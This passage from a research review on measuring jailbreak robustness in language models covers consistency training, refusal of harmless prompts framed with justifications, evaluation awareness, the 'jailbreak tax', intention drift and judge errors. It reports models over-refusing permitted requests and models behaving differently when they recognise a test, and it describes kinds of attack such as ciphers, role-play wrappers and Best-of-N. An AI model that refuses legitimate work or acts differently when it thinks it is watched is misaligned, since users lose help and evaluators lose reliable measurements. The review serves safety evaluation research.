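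More recent research on model internals also suggests that models handle different kinds of attack separately. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser et al., 2025) applied 35 attacks to 300 harmful prompts and trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether an attack would succeed. On familiar kinds of attack, the probes were right at least 70% of the time for all five models and over 80% for three. They often did worse than guessing on kinds of attack left out of their training.

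The exception was a Mistral model without safety training, on which the probes transferred better to new attacks. If safety training partly patches attacks one by one, each patch would add its own cue, which could explain the difference. But the comparison rests on one model, and the probes predict whether an attack succeeds, which is not quite the same as whether the model has recognised it.

### Training a model to match its own plain responses

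Developers can also train a model on pairs of plain and wrapped prompts, so that it learns to respond to both in the same way. Researchers call this consistency training. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, recorded a model's response to each plain request and then trained the model to give that response to the wrapped version. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) writes the quantity that this training minimises as

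loss = −Σ log π(*y* | *x*)

where *y* is the original response to the plain prompt, *x* is a wrapped version of it, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model now gives *y* in response to *x*. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to respond to the wrapped prompt as it did to the plain one. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, this reduced the harmful-compliance rate on one set of jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9%.

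A weakness of this method is that the target responses are fixed before training starts, so the model may memorise how the training examples look. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, replaced the fixed responses with continuous feedback. They started with two copies of the same model, a teacher that never changes and a student that learns. At each step, the student responds to the wrapped prompt. The teacher, which has only the plain prompt, then scores every token (a word or part of a word) by how likely it would have been to produce it. The difference at token *t* is

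δₜ = log π_student(*yₜ* | earlier tokens, wrapped prompt) − log π_teacher(*yₜ* | earlier tokens, plain prompt)

Training reduces this difference, averaged over the student's own responses. If the student starts to comply with a wrapped request that the teacher would refuse, the teacher gives those tokens a low probability and the student learns to avoid them.

Han and colleagues trained three open-weight models on 100 harmful requests, each with jailbroken versions, and tested them on 100 others. The models' harmful-compliance rates under attack fell from 32%, 38% and 36% to 0%, 0% and 1%. The older method did almost as well on these fixed attacks, with rates of 0%, 4% and 0%.

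The two methods differed more when the researchers trained a separate attacking model against each defended one. The attackers succeeded on about 12% and 4% of the test requests against two Qwen models trained with the older method, but only 0% and 1% with the new one. (The older method's average across all three models is 5% in the results section, but the abstract implies 13%.) A model that had only learned to recognize the training wrappers should have done badly against an attacker that could change them, so the new method seems to teach something broader than a list of templates.

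Neither method's formula rewards the model for refusing wrapped prompts more often than plain ones. The new method's average difference is zero when the student responds to the wrapped prompt exactly as the teacher responds to the plain one. If the teacher gives harmful answers to 5% of plain prompts, a perfectly trained student gives them to 5% of wrapped prompts. In theory, consistency training can therefore close the augmentation gap but can't make it negative.

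In practice, this training could make a model refuse wrapped prompts more often than plain ones, because researchers choose which pairs to train on. Irpan and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the model had refused the plain prompt and answered the wrapped one. This was reasonable, since a model that learns to copy its own harmful answers becomes consistently unsafe. But it also means that every target response to a wrapped harmful prompt is a refusal.

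Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a plain request in 10% of attempts. Without the selection, about 10% of the target responses would be harmful answers, and a well-trained model would also answer the wrapped version about 10% of the time. With the selection, all of the targets are refusals, so the rate on the wrapped version could fall close to zero. The plain rate might stay near 10% because the training doesn't include plain prompts. This would produce a reversal of up to 10 percentage points.

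Han and colleagues also chose requests that the model refuses by default. Their teacher's scores still reflect any chance that the teacher would have answered, so the overshoot on the training requests should be smaller. But the student never trains on requests that it would answer in plain form, so it could still learn to refuse them when they are wrapped.

It is unclear whether this has happened. The main results in both papers compare wrapped prompts before and after training, but detecting a reversal requires comparing the trained model's rates on wrapped and plain prompts. There are signs that the older method can overcorrect. Han and colleagues found that it made one of their models, gpt-oss-20b, refuse considerably more harmless requests, and that the model's accuracy on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following fell to single digits. But such general damage would probably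 also make the model less likely to answer plain harmful requests, which would shrink any reversal.

### Harmless requests in the same wrapper

Testers can check whether a model is reacting to the wrapper or to the request inside it by putting harmless requests into the same wrappers they use for harmful ones. A model that reacts only to the wrapper will refuse both, while one that responds to the request itself will refuse only the harmful ones. Testers also need the refusal rate for the same harmless requests without the wrapper, because some models tend to refuse requests about certain subjects however they are phrased.

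Irpan and colleagues ran a version of this test on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 191 harmless prompts that either sound dangerous or imitate the style of jailbreaks. After training on fixed responses, the model answered an average of 75.5% of them. Training the model's internal activity to match across plain and wrapped prompts instead had almost no effect on refusals of harmless prompts, and that version answered 88.3%. However, it was much less safe, complying with an average of 38.1% of harmful requests under attack, compared with 5.7% for the model trained on fixed responses. Because there were so few harmless prompts, the 75.5% figure is uncertain by about nine points either way and the 88.3% figure by about six.

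These refusals may be partly avoidable. Developers normally add examples of harmless requests that look harmful, but Irpan and colleagues left them out to compare the methods on their own. Such examples lower the wrapper's likelihood ratio in the calculation above, because the model learns that harmless users write this way too.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a much larger test. Anthropic generated 5,000 harmless prompts for each of 14 policy areas and added elaborate justifications or academic framing. For example, a simple question about how researchers measure unconscious bias became a request from a psychology student writing a thesis. The figures below are all for English.

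| Model | Refusals of plain harmless prompts | Refusals of justified harmless prompts | Change (points) | Augmentation gap on harmful prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.04% | 8.50% | +8.46 | +0.20 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.04% | 6.01% | +5.97 | +0.38 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.22% | 0.83% | +0.61 | +0.20 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.37% | 0.04% | −0.33 | −0.07 |

Sonnet 4.5 refused almost none of the plain prompts but about one in twelve of the justified ones. The two sets don't share seeds, so different questions could explain some of the increase. They can't be the main reason, because Opus 4.6 answered nearly all of the same justified prompts.

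Anthropic's explanation is that Sonnet 4.5 tends to treat a detailed background story as "a potential attempt to establish false legitimacy". In one example, a medical student described a hospital placement at length and then asked for the common symptoms of chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 declined and listed the detailed set-up among its concerns, while Opus 4.6 answered.

This looks very much like a learned cue. Invented credentials are a common persuasion tactic, so a model trained on such attacks could easily become more likely to refuse prompts with long justifications. Anthropic doesn't trace the refusals to particular training data, though, and they are far from automatic, since Sonnet 4.5 still answered more than 90% of the prompts. Both models also refused less often when they thought before answering. Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate on the justified prompts fell from 11.69% to 5.32%, and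 Haiku 4.5's fell from 7.15% to 4.87%. Perhaps the models react to the justification first and to the question only after some reasoning.

Honest users often explain themselves, so a model that refused everyone who described their job would be much less useful. But few people with a harmless question have any reason to use a template that tells the model to abandon all its rules, so refusing everything in that template, as Claude v1.3 sometimes did, inconveniences hardly anyone.

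Opus 4.5 showed the same tendency slightly. Opus 4.6 no longer appears to have it, and refused fewer justified prompts than plain ones. Anthropic suggests this is because the justified set is only in English and excludes explosives, a subject on which Opus 4.6 was especially cautious. The table's English figures already account for language, so the remaining 0.33-point gap must come from explosives or other differences between the two sets.

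A low refusal rate might also mean that a model is too trusting. Anthropic tested requests with unclear intentions and found that Opus 4.6 tended to take technical questions at face value. When asked about machining a firearm-related part, it began with general advice on milling, while Opus 4.5 immediately brought up firearms. But Opus 4.6 gave safe responses to more than 99% of the disguised harmful requests, so it wasn't answering everything.

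The last column of the table doesn't fit well with the idea that learned cues cause reversals. If they did, the models most suspicious of wrapped harmless prompts should also have done better on disguised harmful prompts than on plain ones. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the most suspicious, and both did slightly worse on the disguised prompts. Only Opus 4.6 had a reversal, and it showed no suspicion of justifications.

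Anthropic altered the two sets in different ways, which weakens this evidence. It added justifications to the harmless prompts but made the harmful ones less explicit, which gives a model fewer cues to react to. The Opus 4.6 reversal is also small enough to be noise, and the clearest signs of a learned cue come from Claude v1.3 and Sonnet 4.5, models with no reversal. Linking learned cues to reversals would require putting harmful and harmless seeds into the same known template and finding both a reversal on the harmful ones and extra refusals on the harmless ones.

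### Whether the model has recognised a test

Models might also refuse augmented prompts more often because these prompts look like test questions. Ordinary users rarely write in cipher or phrase a criminal request as a theological treatise. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, might make it more cautious. This could cause reversals only if models recognised augmented prompts as tests more often than plain ones and refused more as a result.

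There appears to be no direct evidence from 2025 or 2026 that models recognise augmented prompts as tests more often than plain versions of the same seeds. They may not, because a blunt request for help with a crime, without context, also looks like a test question. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) ran four versions of open-weight reasoning models on benchmarks made up largely of openly harmful requests. Between 12.6% and 51.8% of the models' written reasoning mentioned being tested, depending on the model and the benchmark.

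There is more evidence on whether recognition leads to refusal, but the results conflict. In *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that newer open-weight models mention being tested more often and that this inflates their measured safety. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. It cites an experiment by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who added statements about being tested to models' reasoning and found little effect on behaviour. It also cites a study in which models scored safer after training on documents about how evaluations work, even though the models never mentioned being tested.

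Feng and colleagues offer a reason for the disagreement. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, they located the neurons (individual units inside the model) that were most distinctively active when the model wrote about being tested. When they held these neurons at their usual level for other text, the model almost stopped mentioning tests, and it also refused less. On the face of it, this suggests that awareness of the test had been causing refusals.

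But refusals also fell on questions where the model never mentioned a test. Holding 30,000 of the neurons steady lowered the refusal rate on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while doing the same to randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 54.5%. Across all questions, the loss of written remarks about a test explained only 4–10% of the fall in refusals, and the true share could be zero. About half came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusal. The remaining 39–47% is an upper limit on the effect of awareness that the model didn't put into words.

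Recognising a test and refusing a request therefore share some internal mechanisms, at least in this model. Suppressing one will partly suppress the other, whether or not recognition normally causes refusal. Earlier experiments that suppressed recognition and found fewer refusals are weaker evidence than they seemed that recognition causes refusal.

Recognising a prompt as a test can also make a model less cautious. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined Qwen3-32B's reasoning on a set of safety prompts and found that the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of capabilities than when it treated the prompt as a test of safety. A cipher or a literary puzzle looks a lot like a test of capabilities, so recognising it as a test could well make a harmful answer more likely.

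Framing effects also vary widely between models. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open-weight models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. Of these, 24 could tell tests from other contexts better than chance, though none did so very well. Presenting a request as hypothetical lowered outright refusals by 5.8 points. Of 140 framing effects on harmful prompts from HarmBench, 21 were statistically significant, with compliance rising by as much as 30 points. About 7 of the 140 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and the 119 that did not pass showed no detectable difference.

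In Sonnet 4.5, the effects of learned cues may be hard to separate from those of recognizing a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment from the model's system card in which Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then said much less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. An invented backstory could plausibly activate the same features, since it suggests both a dishonest user and an artificial test.

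Putting harmless requests in jailbreak templates can't show whether a model is reacting to the template or recognizing a test, because these prompts also look like tests. A better comparison would keep the template but vary how realistic its context is, for instance by placing the prompt in the middle of an ordinary conversation. If refusals fell, test recognition would be the more likely cause, whereas if they stayed the same, the template would be.

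## When rewriting prevents a harmful answer without any refusal

A model can have a higher safe rate on augmented prompts than on plain ones without being any safer, and without recognising the template or the test. It may fail to decode the request, lose track of it inside a long wrapper, or attempt an answer and get it wrong. The rewriting may also have changed the request so much that even a complete answer does no harm.

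### Understanding, willingness and competence

To give a harmful answer, a model has to understand the request, not refuse it, and then produce something good enough to be harmful. The rate is therefore a product of three factors:

harmful-compliance rate = *u* × *w* × *c*

Here *u* is the share of prompts that the model understands, *w* is the share of those that it doesn't refuse, and *c* is the share of the remaining prompts that get a competent harmful answer. Safety training mainly aims to lower *w*, the model's willingness.

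In the invented example from the first section, augmentation cut harmful answers from 12 to 6 out of 100. Suppose the model understood all the plain prompts but only 40 of the augmented ones.

| | Plain prompts | Augmented prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Understood (*u*) | 100 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Not refused, of those understood (*w*) | 20 of 100 | 15 of 40 |
| Harmful answer, of those not refused (*c*) | 12 of 20 | 6 of 15 |
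| Harmful-compliance rate | 1.00 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 12% | 0.40 × 0.375 × 0.40 = 6% |

Augmentation raised the model's willingness to answer from 20% to 37.5%, which is what an attacker wants. Harmful answers still halved, because the model interpreted fewer prompts correctly and its answers were worse. The 60 prompts it couldn't interpret accounted for 40 of its 65 refusals, so most refusals had nothing to do with recognising harm. Those prompts also accounted for 20 of its 29 harmless answers.

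More generally, the augmented set is easier whenever

(*u* × *c* on augmented prompts) / (*u* × *c* on plain prompts) < (*w* on plain prompts) / (*w* on augmented prompts)

The left side is the share of the model's ability that survives augmentation, which in the example is 0.16 / 0.60, or 27%. The right side is 0.20 / 0.375, or 53%. To make the test harder, the attack would have had to preserve more than 53% of the model's ability.

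### The first measurements of answer quality

In 2024, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published attack that had reportedly succeeded 43% of the time on GPT-4 just by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. The responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent. The researchers concluded that many papers counted any response without a refusal as a success, and they proposed a score that also depends on quality:

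score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and a judge rates the other two on a five-point scale, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score combines willingness with answer quality, so an unrefused prompt could score low because the model misunderstood the request or answered badly.

To measure the damage to ability alone, Souly and colleagues ran 37 jailbreaks in two settings where refusal should play little part. They sent harmful requests to Dolphin, an open model whose developers had removed its safety training, and harmless exam questions to GPT-4o. In both settings, the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals in ordinary models tended to damage the answers most. The first version of *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* reports that some jailbreaks cut GPT-4's accuracy on the exam questions from 78% to 35%, even after excluding responses that didn't choose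 one of the options.

These experiments show the trade-off between willingness and ability, but they weren't designed to find reversals. The researchers chose harmful requests that leading models already refused in plain form, so rewriting the requests could hardly reduce the number of harmful answers.

A year later, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, replaced the judge's opinion with an answer key. Few people can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, but anyone can check a sum. The researchers instructed or trained Llama models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, broke those refusals with eight attacks, and marked the answers. They defined

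jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy under attack) / baseline accuracy

where accuracy under attack counts only the questions that the model didn't refuse. The tax therefore measures the loss of understanding and competence separately from any change in willingness.

The loss of accuracy varied enormously between attacks. Attacks in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the prompt reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, while filling the prompt with examples of compliant conversations reduced it very little. The attacks that got past refusals most often didn't consistently cause the smallest or the largest losses. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the model's own safety training to produce refusals, rewording maths problems to sound criminal. Two of the rewriting attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%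 across the attacks tested.

Questions with known answers are the most direct way to test whether a wrapper has damaged a model's ability, although *JailMeter* reasonably objects that mathematics and biology questions may not resemble real malicious requests.

### Smaller losses in more capable models

Nikolić and colleagues found a similarly high tax on Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which suggested that greater capability wouldn't reduce it. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of newer models, reached the opposite conclusion. It tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless biology questions. Nineteen used ciphers, and the others used methods such as role-play, injected instructions and optimised strings of text.

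The Anthropic researchers report the relative losses in the first and last rows below. The other figures are averages of the accuracies they published for each set of questions.

| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Average accuracy with a jailbreak | Average relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
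| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

Most of the loss in the last row comes from one set of questions, on planning cloning experiments, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. The average loss on the other four sets was about 3.5%.

Better decoding explains much of the improvement. Zhu and colleagues found that decoding success correlated strongly with accuracy (*r* = 0.79) in three models' responses to difficult science questions. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks without ciphers lowered Haiku 4.5's accuracy considerably, but generally lowered that of the more capable models by less than 10%.

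Even a model that can read the question may not answer it well. The models lost an average of 21.8% on the questions that demanded the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that relied mainly on recall. In a preliminary test on longer tasks, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40% of its score on average. Some of that loss may come from the set-up, because for the cipher attacks the researchers told the model to keep working in cipher throughout. Without that instruction, it decoded the task once and continued in plain text.

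The losses in the table are probably smaller than those in an ordinary safety benchmark. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of eliciting an answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might, whereas a static benchmark usually sends one fixed version. The questions were also multiple-choice, and in the two-step versions the options were in plain text even when the question was in cipher.

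Guessing hides some of the accuracy lost to rewriting. On a set of four-option biosecurity questions, Haiku 4.5 fell from 82.2% to 55.1%, a relative loss of 33%. Subtracting the 25 points a model would get by guessing leaves a fall from 57.2 to 30.1, or 47%. For Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, the same correction raises the loss only from about 2% to 3%. Harmful requests don't come with a list of options, so the true difference between weak and strong models is probably larger than the table suggests.

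Models from the same period can also differ greatly in what they understand. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, asked five models, all now old, to decode harmless texts in a simple letter-shift cipher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced 99% of the texts exactly, GPT-4o 90%, GPT-4o-mini 58%, Mistral Large 8% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 4%. Harmful requests in that cipher would have tested Claude's safety, but Gemini's safe rate would have looked excellent mostly because the model could rarely decode them.

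Encoded prompts can therefore become harder tests as models improve. Suppose a successor to the model in the invented example reads every augmented prompt and answers it as competently as a plain one. If it is just as willing to help as the old model, its harmful-compliance rate under attack is 1.00 × 0.375 × 0.60, or 22.5%, and the augmentation gap goes from −6 to +10.5 points.

Templates in ordinary English tend to show the opposite trend. Models can usually read them from the start, so greater capability adds little to *u*, while training on the published wording lowers *w*. An old set of role-play prompts may therefore become easier while an equally old set of ciphers becomes harder. This difference isn't inevitable, since developers can train on ciphers too, and a model that decodes a request is more likely to notice that it is harmful.

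Failed comprehension doesn't explain the published reversals very well. Anthropic's higher-difficulty prompts are in ordinary English, which Opus 4.6 can read. In MLCommons v1.0, the reversals occurred in larger models, not in the smaller ones, which should have had more trouble with complicated attacks.

The sizes of the effects don't fit failed comprehension well either. For Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, an attack needs to raise willingness by only about 8% of its original level to cancel the average loss of ability, compared with about 50% for Haiku 4.5. Grok 4.1's apparent fall from 7% to 2% would require a loss of ability of more than 70%, even if the templates didn't raise willingness at all. Individual ciphers might cause a loss that large, but it is more than twice the average for the weakest Claude model. Failed comprehension explains the weak results of particular attacks better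 than it explains a reversal in a strong model's average.

### When the rewritten prompt asks for something else

If rewriting removes the original request from a prompt, a model can't recover it, however well it reads the prompt. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, warn that disguising a request can distort its meaning, and that the response can drift even further from the original. They call this "intention shift". In one of their examples, the seed was about physical assault, but the response discussed assault on the internet. The response was harmful, but it didn't help with what the seed asked for.

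Responses are sorted into five classes: rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful. An unhelpful response is too vague to act on, and an incorrect one contains errors that would make the plan fail, so both usually indicate a lack of competence. An irrelevant response is harder to interpret, because either the prompt no longer asked for the right thing or the model strayed from the request. Testers have to compare the augmented prompt with its seed to find out which.

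Let *s* be the share of rewritten prompts that still ask for the harmful thing in the seed. If the others draw no harmful answers, then

harmful-compliance rate = *s* × *u* × *w* × *c*

with the last three factors measured only on prompts that kept their intent. Suppose that a model gives harmful answers to 12% of plain requests and that the rewriting softens a quarter of them. If nothing else changes, the rate falls to 0.75 × 12% = 9%. That is a reversal of 3 points for a model that reads every prompt perfectly.

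A control experiment in *The Jailbreak Tax* suggests that a model can do a lot of damage when it rewrites questions. Nikolić and colleagues had GPT-4o reword school maths problems to involve crime, then reword those to involve harmless things such as unicorns and potions. Llama 3.1 405B solved 95.1% of ordinary problems from the original collection but only 52.0% of the fantasy versions. The two sets may not contain exactly the same problems, and the odd subject matter may have confused the model. But odd subject matter shouldn't make arithmetic that much harder, so GPT-4o had probably spoiled many of the problems by rewriting them.

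The researchers expected rewriting to damage some problems, so they kept a crime-themed problem only if the tested model could solve its fantasy version. Most safety benchmarks have no answer key, so if rewriting damaged a harmful request in a similar way, the model's failure to answer it could easily go unnoticed and count as a safe response.

Drift may also help explain why the studies of Llama and Claude models reached different conclusions about capability. The attacks that most reduced the Llama models' accuracy used a second model to rewrite the prompt, and a larger model can't restore a number that the rewriting has deleted. All the attacks on the Claude models used fixed wrappers or ciphers, which leave the question recoverable. Drift can't be the whole explanation, because one rewriting attack still reduced accuracy by more than 40% on the hardest maths problems, even though the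 researchers had told the attacking model to preserve the core of the question.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic published one harmful request in its "original" and "transformed" forms. In the original, the user describes a plan to recruit vulnerable minors online and sexually exploit them. In the transformed version, the user still asks how to find isolated young people, approach them with offers of help and keep some control over them, but doesn't mention sexual exploitation or identify the young people as minors.

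Much of the harm remains in the rewritten request, because detailed advice on finding and controlling isolated young people would help a trafficker whatever reason the user gave. But the new wording, unlike the original, also permits an innocent reading. A model could take it as a clumsy question from a housing charity and answer it fully and harmlessly by explaining how to work through registered agencies with proper safeguards.

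The example shows that a rewrite can make a request "less explicit" in two ways. It can remove the stated purpose, which takes away a warning sign and should make the test harder, or it can remove part of the requested help, which makes the test easier because the answer can do less harm. These two changes are difficult to separate when the harm depends largely on the purpose. A message offering someone a job, for example, is dangerous only because of what the sender intends, whereas instructions for a weapon are dangerous even without a stated motive.

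We can't tell from one example how many of the 70,000 harder prompts drifted. Many must have remained harmful, since three of the four models did slightly worse on them than on the plain set. But drift would have lowered every model's failure rate on the harder set, and even a little could have contributed to Opus 4.6's tiny reversal.

### Observations that separate these causes from better refusal

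Better refusal, failed comprehension and drift should lead to different results in three tests.

| Test | Better refusal | Failed comprehension or execution | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model what the prompt requests | Matches the seed | Wrong or missing, unless the model fails only at the answer | Accurate, but milder than the seed |
| Alter harmless questions in the same way | Correct answers | Wrong answers, or refusals of unreadable text | Good answers, possibly to changed questions |
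| Send the harmful prompts to a version of the model without safety training | Harmful answers | Poor or irrelevant answers | Competent but harmless answers |

The old cipher experiment contains examples of the first two columns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 99% of the harmless texts exactly but only 64% of the harmful instructions. It could read the cipher, so Maskey and colleagues attribute this kind of drop to safety training. Gemini 1.5 Pro decoded 4% of the harmless texts and 2% of the harmful ones, which suggests it could hardly read the cipher.

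A model with a high refusal rate may still have failed to understand the requests. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four small open-weight models on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones about similar subjects. When they replaced letters with lookalike characters and added a wrapper to tell the model about the encoding, Mistral 7B's refusals of harmful requests rose from 38% to 91%. Its refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1% to 63%, so it would have looked much safer only in a test limited to harmful requests.

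All four models could usually decode the lookalike characters, so failure to read them wasn't the main reason Mistral refused. When requests were written in mathematical bold letters instead, Mistral refused all of them, harmful and harmless, and a decoding check showed that it could read none of them. If only harmful prompts had been tested, both results would have looked like strong safety. The harmless requests show that refusal no longer depended much on harm, and the decoding check shows whether the model had understood the text.

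Zhang and colleagues also tested the wrapper with the request inside it left in plain text. The wrapper alone raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83%, so that model was mostly reacting to the wrapper, as with the learned cues in the previous section. Qwen2.5 7B barely reacted to the wrapper, refusing 12% of harmless requests compared with 11% in plain form, but the encoding raised its rate to 33%. Because the models differed so much, a result from one can't show why another refuses. All four have 7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

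The test without safety training is the most informative of the three because it removes most refusals and leaves the prompt and the model's ability unchanged. It is also the hardest for outsiders to run, and Nikolić and colleagues have asked developers to give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training. When no such version is available, a different uncensored model, such as Dolphin, can stand in. If that model produces a harmful answer that fulfills the seed prompt's request, the augmented prompt has kept the seed's intent and at least one model can understand it. A failure is less informative, because the substitute may be worse at understanding the prompt than the model under test.

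## Scoring errors that can create or hide a reversal

All of these rates depend on a judge's labels, and judges make two kinds of mistake. They miss some harmful answers, and they wrongly flag some safe responses. If a judge misses a share *m* of the harmful answers and flags a share *f* of the safe responses, then

measured rate = *h* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*) × *f*

where *h* is the true harmful-compliance rate. If *m* and *f* are the same for plain and augmented prompts, it follows that

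measured gap = (1 − *m* − *f*) × true gap

If a judge misses 20% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones on both plain and augmented prompts, a true gap of 10 percentage points will be measured as 7. For any judge that does better than guessing, the miss rate and false-flag rate add up to less than 100%, so having the same error rates on both kinds of prompt shrinks the gap without changing its sign. Such a judge can create a false reversal, or hide a real one, only if its error rates differ between plain and augmented prompts.

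### Traces of the disguise in the response

Scoring errors are likely to differ between augmented and plain prompts, because the disguise tends to affect the form of the response. A model may refuse in character, put harmful instructions inside a story, surround them with disclaimers, or return a half-decoded cipher. Plain requests more often get a short refusal or a direct answer.

*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters for such responses. It put each of 100 harmful requests into nine kinds of wrapper and sent them to Qwen2.5 7B. Eight judges then sorted the same 900 responses into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The share they labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 24.8% (gpt-oss-20b).

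The three smallest judges mostly mislabelled harmful answers as evasions. The reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 26 answers to requests framed as fiction as compliant. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B agreed on none of them, while gpt-oss-20b agreed on all 26. For requests rewritten in the past tense, Llama agreed on 3 of 45 compliant answers and Gemma on none. The judges' instructions described evasion as deflecting into fiction, role-play or educational overviews without harmful detail. The small judges seem to have reacted to the style and overlooked the harmful detail.

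Errors like these can produce a false reversal. Qwen3 8B, the best of the three small judges, recognised 53 of the 152 answers (35%) that the reference judge labelled compliant. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of plain requests and 20% of augmented ones. If Qwen3 8B caught 90% of the harmful answers to plain requests (an invented figure) and 35% of those to augmented ones, it would report rates of 9% and 7%. The results would show a 2-point reversal, even though the true rate was 10 points higher for augmented requests.

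A judge that never labels a response as compliant can still agree often with a better judge. Llama 3.1 8B labelled none of a second model's responses as compliant, yet it agreed with the reference judge 78.0% of the time because most of the responses were refusals, which both judges recognised. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often each judge used each label, since a count of 180 evasions and no compliant responses would alert readers to the problem.

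The reference judge probably undercounts compliance too. Human annotators put the compliance rate at 27.1%, compared with the judge's 16.5% on the same items, although the human estimate is only as precise as one based on 59 independent labels.

Refusal rates also depend on other scoring decisions. If a user asks how to steal card data and the model explains how to protect it, a judge could call the response a refusal or an evasion. Settling that question and two others raised one judge's non-refusal rate by 16.3 points, while its compliance rate rose only from 21.8% to 22.0%. A reversal in refusal rates could therefore come from how a tester classifies harmless answers, which wouldn't affect the safe rate.

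Responses to plain prompts can be hard for a judge to score. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four open-weight models under several attacks and under direct prompting. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, one widely used judge correctly classified only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct prompts, which were among the hardest to judge for that model. The same judge reached 58% on direct prompts to a larger Gemma model.

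These accuracies are lower than the same judges would achieve on a whole benchmark, because people labelled only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the obvious refusals. The comparison still shows that a judge's accuracy can depend on the model being tested as well as on the attack.

False alarms matter most when an attack gets many attempts. Best-of-N can send thousands of versions of one request, each with small random changes, and testers usually count the attack as successful if the judge flags any response. A judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000 has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 attempts. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

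### Judges compared on the same 330 responses

*JailMeter* compares judges on GPT-4o-mini's responses to 11 kinds of attack. The researchers removed explicit refusals, which are easy to score, and labelled 330 of the remaining responses by hand. An attack counted as successful only if the model understood the harmful request and answered it completely. The published rates imply that 73 of the 330 responses, or 22%, met this standard.

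Precision is the share of flagged responses that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flagged. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the harmful-compliance rate each judge would have reported for these responses. Most of the judges are named after the attack or benchmark that introduced them.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Share flagged as harmful |
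|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar | 29.09% | 23.61% | 98.63% | 92% |
| PastTense | 69.39% | 39.86% | 75.34% | 42% |
| ADC | 80.30% | 53.45% | 84.93% | 35% |
| CodeAttack | 75.15% | 46.09% | 72.60% | 35% |
| HarmBench (prompted) | 79.70% | 52.68% | 80.82% | 34% |
| JailMeter | 97.27% | 93.24% | 94.52% | 22% |
| StrongREJECT | 80.89% | 69.23% | 25.71% | 8% |
| I-FSJ | 77.88% | none flagged | 0% | 0% |

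Accuracy alone is a poor measure of these judges. I-FSJ flagged no responses, yet it was more accurate than CodeAttack, PastTense and JailbreakRadar because 78% of the responses were unsuccessful. ADC and StrongREJECT have almost the same accuracy, but ADC overcounts harmful answers by 13 points and StrongREJECT undercounts them by 14.

JailbreakRadar overcounts because it tends to score any cooperative response as a success, even one that doesn't deliver what the user asked for. Such responses are common when a model has misread a cipher or when rewriting has changed the request, so a judge like this would tend to hide a reversal caused by either problem. A judge that flags nothing would report no gap between plain and augmented prompts, whatever the model did.

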